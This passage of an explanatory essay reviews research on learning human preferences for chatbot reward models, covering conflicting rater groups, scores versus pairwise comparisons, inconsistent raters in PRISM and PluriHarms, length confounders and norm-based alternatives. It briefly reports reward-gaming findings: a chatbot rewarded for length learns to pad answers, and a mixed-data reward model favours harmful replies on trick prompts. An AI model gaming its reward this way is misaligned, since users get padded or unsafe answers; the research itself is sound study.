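A developer could ask students how much the information matters to them. This new kind of data might well settle whether the gain is closer to 2 or to 10. But somebody would have to decide whether one student's 10 equals another's, and whether to add the students' gains together at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving weight to strong feelings can be dangerous when a few people have extreme ones.

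They also tested whether a reward model could at least detect that something was missing. They used a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful and honest answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of choices, without labels to distinguish them, preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model trained only on the judgements about harm did so on 4 percent, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

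The researchers' alternative gives each answer a range of scores. The answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpful set and 77 percent for the harmless set, but only 53 percent when the researchers combined the two. This drop correctly indicated that people were applying different standards. When the researchers favoured answers that scored well even near the bottom of their range, one version of the method preferred the harmful answer on only 13 percent of the trick prompts, and it recognised helpful answers almost as well as the ordinary model. Although the data revealed the conflict, resolving it cautiously was the researchers' decision.

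Pairwise comparisons may not even reveal which groups exist. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half ranks them B, A, C and half ranks them C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the types of people behind them, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers to do so. In this example, recording who made each choice would also help. Either remedy would cost much less than collecting another million anonymous comparisons.

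### Scores or comparisons?

So far we have assumed that each person has a ranking and reports it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* by collecting scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and choices between pairs of the same answers. The scores and choices disagreed in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. That figure includes pairs that had equal scores but where people preferred one answer, so the share of outright reversals is lower. Disagreements were more common when the answers seemed close in quality. People tended to give higher scores to answers packed with information, but to pay more attention to accuracy when they saw two answers side by side.

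The format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to select answers from the same language model. The training feedback came from an AI system because human feedback was too expensive. When people judged by choosing between answers, the system trained on choices improved on the original by 11.2 percentage points, and the system trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by giving scores, the system trained on choices improved by 4 points and the one trained on scores by 5. A developer who tests a system with the same kind of question used to train it may therefore overestimate how much people like it.

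A more careful study suggests that scores and pairwise comparisons each have strengths. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each type of painting. The same experts scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs on qualities such as brushwork and composition. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when derived from scores (0.697). Comparisons still produced closer agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements in each format.

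Comparisons probably help because two experts can agree on which painting is better while using the 1-to-5 scale differently. But comparisons alone can't show whether the best painting is excellent or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order from the comparisons and set the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Their results show that some of the conflict between formats comes from how people use numbers, and that better design can reduce it. They don't show that experts are right when they agree. Also, most people who judge chatbots have no shared training in what to look for.

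### The same greeting at 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues checked something more basic, whether people give the same answer to the same question twice. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots in which users scored the replies, some users had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One user gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a user's scores for an identical reply from the same chatbot differed by at least 15 points. Sorting these by hand, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

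These proportions describe only the 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores conflicted. The proportions also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. Because the researchers had decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, they had to class conflicting scores for greetings as non-attitudes. Of the 683 pairs of similar items they first considered in PRISM, 20 percent had conflicting scores. In a much larger pool of pairs in an appendix, the rate was about 55 percent, so the size of the problem depends heavily on what counts as the same item.

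Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of rewording with a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. They found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. People's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

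The paper's most striking claim comes from simulated panels of five judges, which decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful. According to the main text, filtering out the less consistent judges changed the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The appendix gives lower figures. Compared with panels drawn from all the judges, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6 percent figure may be the sum of these, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. If so, removing the less consistent judges changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11 percent.

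The way they measured consistency for this test is a bigger problem. They compared how much each person's scores varied among different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among random selections of that person's scores. They didn't use repeated or reworded prompts. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written prompts at many levels of harm. Someone who gives a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to a request for methods might count as inconsistent, though she may just be reading carefully.

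This matters because the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the overall result towards leniency, so it won't average out as random noise would. Lenient people may instead make finer distinctions, in which case the filter removes an opinion along with some noise. Researchers could test this by repeating the same prompts a week later and checking whether the people the filter excluded change their scores more than the others do.

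Another objection is that statisticians already have models of noisy judges, with separate settings for each person. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such models blur the difference between an answer that contains no information about someone's values and one that contains some, but only for a given wording. They also reject the suggestion that people weren't paying attention, because the conflicts persist among those who passed attention checks. In response to concerns about cost, they say that even a small set of repeated items would help. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in the data companies use, or whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

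Testing how well reward models predict new judgements wouldn't settle that last question. We could train one model on all the judgements and another on the filtered ones, but the filtered model would have an advantage if the new judgements came from consistent people, and the unfiltered model would if they came from everyone. We would need some other measure of success, such as whether people still think a month later that the chatbot's advice was good.

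### Disagreements worth keeping

Li and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between judges is informative, though developers often treat it as noise and take the majority view. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Together, these traits accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores, while features of the prompts accounted for 27 percent. Still, models that took account of who was judging predicted individual scores better than models that predicted the same score for every judge.

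Someone who has been harassed may notice a threat that others miss, and she may also worry about messages that would hurt hardly anyone. The data can show that experience of abuse predicts how people score messages. To decide whether it makes her a better judge, we could check whether the messages she flags lead to harm more often than the ones she doesn't. If people agree about a joke's likely consequences but still disagree about whether it is acceptable, there may be nothing further to check.

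The two studies of the same 150 prompts are compatible. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits hardly predict who is inconsistent, so inconsistency doesn't seem to be just a proxy for belonging to a minority. A developer could repeat questions to find unstable answers, then preserve the disagreements between people whose answers are stable. But a majority and a minority with stable answers may still want the same chatbot to respond differently. Giving each user a personal version can help when a reply affects only that user, but not when someone asks for instructions that could hurt somebody else.

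### Did they like the answer or its length?

Even if everyone agreed and never changed their minds, the reward model might misidentify what they value. Suppose people choose the more accurate answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and in 900 of those pairs the more accurate answer is also the longer one. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will predict 90 percent of the choices correctly. The developer then rewards the chatbot for high scores, and the chatbot learns to write long answers. Length is a confounder here because it is correlated with accuracy, which is what people were choosing.

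The other 100 pairs can reveal the mistake. If the longer answer had been more accurate in all 1,000, no analysis of the choices could have separated the two explanations, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

This is a real risk in practice. Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that rewarding a language model purely for length reproduced most of the improvement they got from a trained reward model. But the problem isn't universal, since Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers their judges preferred and those they rejected. We can measure length in each dataset, but a confident tone is harder to measure, and there may be other confounders nobody has thought of.

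Researchers who study cause and effect have identified the conditions for separating such influences, and in 2025 Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar applied this work to preference learning. The data must include enough answers that have one quality without the other, such as short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones. In addition, no unrecorded factor must influence both which answers people see and how they judge them. Suppose most of the medical questions in a dataset come from nurses, who like blunt replies. The reward model may learn that medical questions call for bluntness, and a frightened patient will then get a blunt reply too. Assigning questions to judges at random would remove this problem, but people would then be judging answers to questions they never wanted to ask.

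An experiment can be more direct. We could add two paragraphs of padding to an answer and see how often people prefer the longer version. This works if the padding changes only the length. Changing only the tone is harder, because an answer rewritten to sound less certain may also make a weaker claim.

Even after a perfect experiment, the developer has to decide whether length should count. If people choose a padded answer 65 percent of the time, length causes some of their choices. One developer might call this a bias and remove it, while another might say that people like thorough answers and are entitled to them. As with the pension default, whether length is irrelevant depends on what people care about. We could ask the judges whether they want length to count, and many would probably say no, but the developer would still have to decide whether that overrides the choices they made.

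### Training people to fit the model

If people don't answer as the model assumes, a developer can improve the model or change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach. Volunteers watched pairs of short clips in which a vehicle moved around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Knox and colleagues had already compared the study's two main models. In one, people choose the clip with more points, and in the other, they choose the clip with better decisions.

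The researchers used three methods to push people towards one model or the other. Showing people the relevant totals worked for both models. Teaching them to calculate the totals themselves also worked for both, though each group had only 10 people. But when people moved on to a different game, the training influenced their choices only for the simpler model, which counts points.

The third method was to change the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead moved people significantly towards judging decisions.

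Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is reasonable in these experiments, because the researchers had told everyone what each coin and each move was worth, so they could check whether a machine recovered those values from people's choices. It often did so more reliably after people had been influenced. But in one experiment, people trained to count points did so accurately, and the machine still learned worse behaviour from them than from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what point totals can reveal. So people can answer exactly as a model assumes and still give a machine less useful information.

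Nobody tells chatbot users how much honesty should count when they judge a reply. If a user already knows what she wants, training her to judge replies may make her feedback a more accurate measure of her preferences without changing them. But if she has no settled view about how a chatbot should discuss her divorce, learning to judge replies by their "immediate outcomes" may give her one.

One test would be to train two similar groups of people to answer in different ways, then infer each group's values using the model it was trained to follow. If the training affected only how people express themselves, the two sets of values should match, provided the answers contain enough information to identify those values. If they didn't match, either one of the models would be wrong or the training would have changed what people wanted. Asking both groups a neutral question some months later could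 help distinguish these explanations.

Pukdee and colleagues mention an even simpler way to make the Bradley–Terry model fit. A developer can use one program to write good answers and another to write bad ones, then record the good answers as the winners. The model then fits the data automatically. But the scores reflect which program the developer thought was better, and the developer can produce the whole dataset without asking anyone what they prefer.

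People may also change their answers because they know what the answers are for. In a 2024 study by Lauren Treiman and colleagues, people decided whether to accept a share of a sum of money. Those who thought their decisions would train an AI system were more willing to reject unfair offers, even though this cost them money. It seems odd to call this a measurement error, because they may have been thinking about how the system ought to behave, while the others were thinking about what they would accept.

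### Norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues reject the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good accountant, for example, won't hide some of a client's income even if the client wants him to. We can know that he shouldn't without measuring how much the client wants it or comparing the client's wish with those of other taxpayers.

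This approach avoids some of the problems with preferences. In the college example, well-off students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, but they might still agree that a good adviser tells students about ways to pay for college, just as patients accept that a doctor has to ask some questions that don't apply to them. We could then set the standard without working out whether poorer students gain 2 units or 10. Written standards also let people see what the system is supposed to do and argue about it, which is hard to do with the numbers inside a reward model.

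But we would need evidence about what people accept, and most of it would come from asking them. Their answers might depend on whether the question mentions the student who misses out on a grant or the student who has to read an irrelevant paragraph. Judges would also have to apply the standards to particular replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that people who apply principles such as helpfulness and honesty have a lot of discretion in interpreting them and often disagree. A developer who turned those judgements into a reward model would still have to decide which cases to include and how to combine the results.

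Agreement isn't guaranteed either. Some people think an assistant should help any adult who asks about a dangerous drug, and others think it should refuse. They might negotiate a compromise, such as giving information about safety but not about suppliers. If they can't agree, somebody has to decide whether to take a vote, which groups get a say, and whether some protections should hold whatever the result. Tan and colleagues can reply that societies already settle such questions for doctors, teachers and accountants, often without agreeing about what is valuable in life. But those professions took a long time to develop their standards, and they still revise them when patients, parents or clients object.
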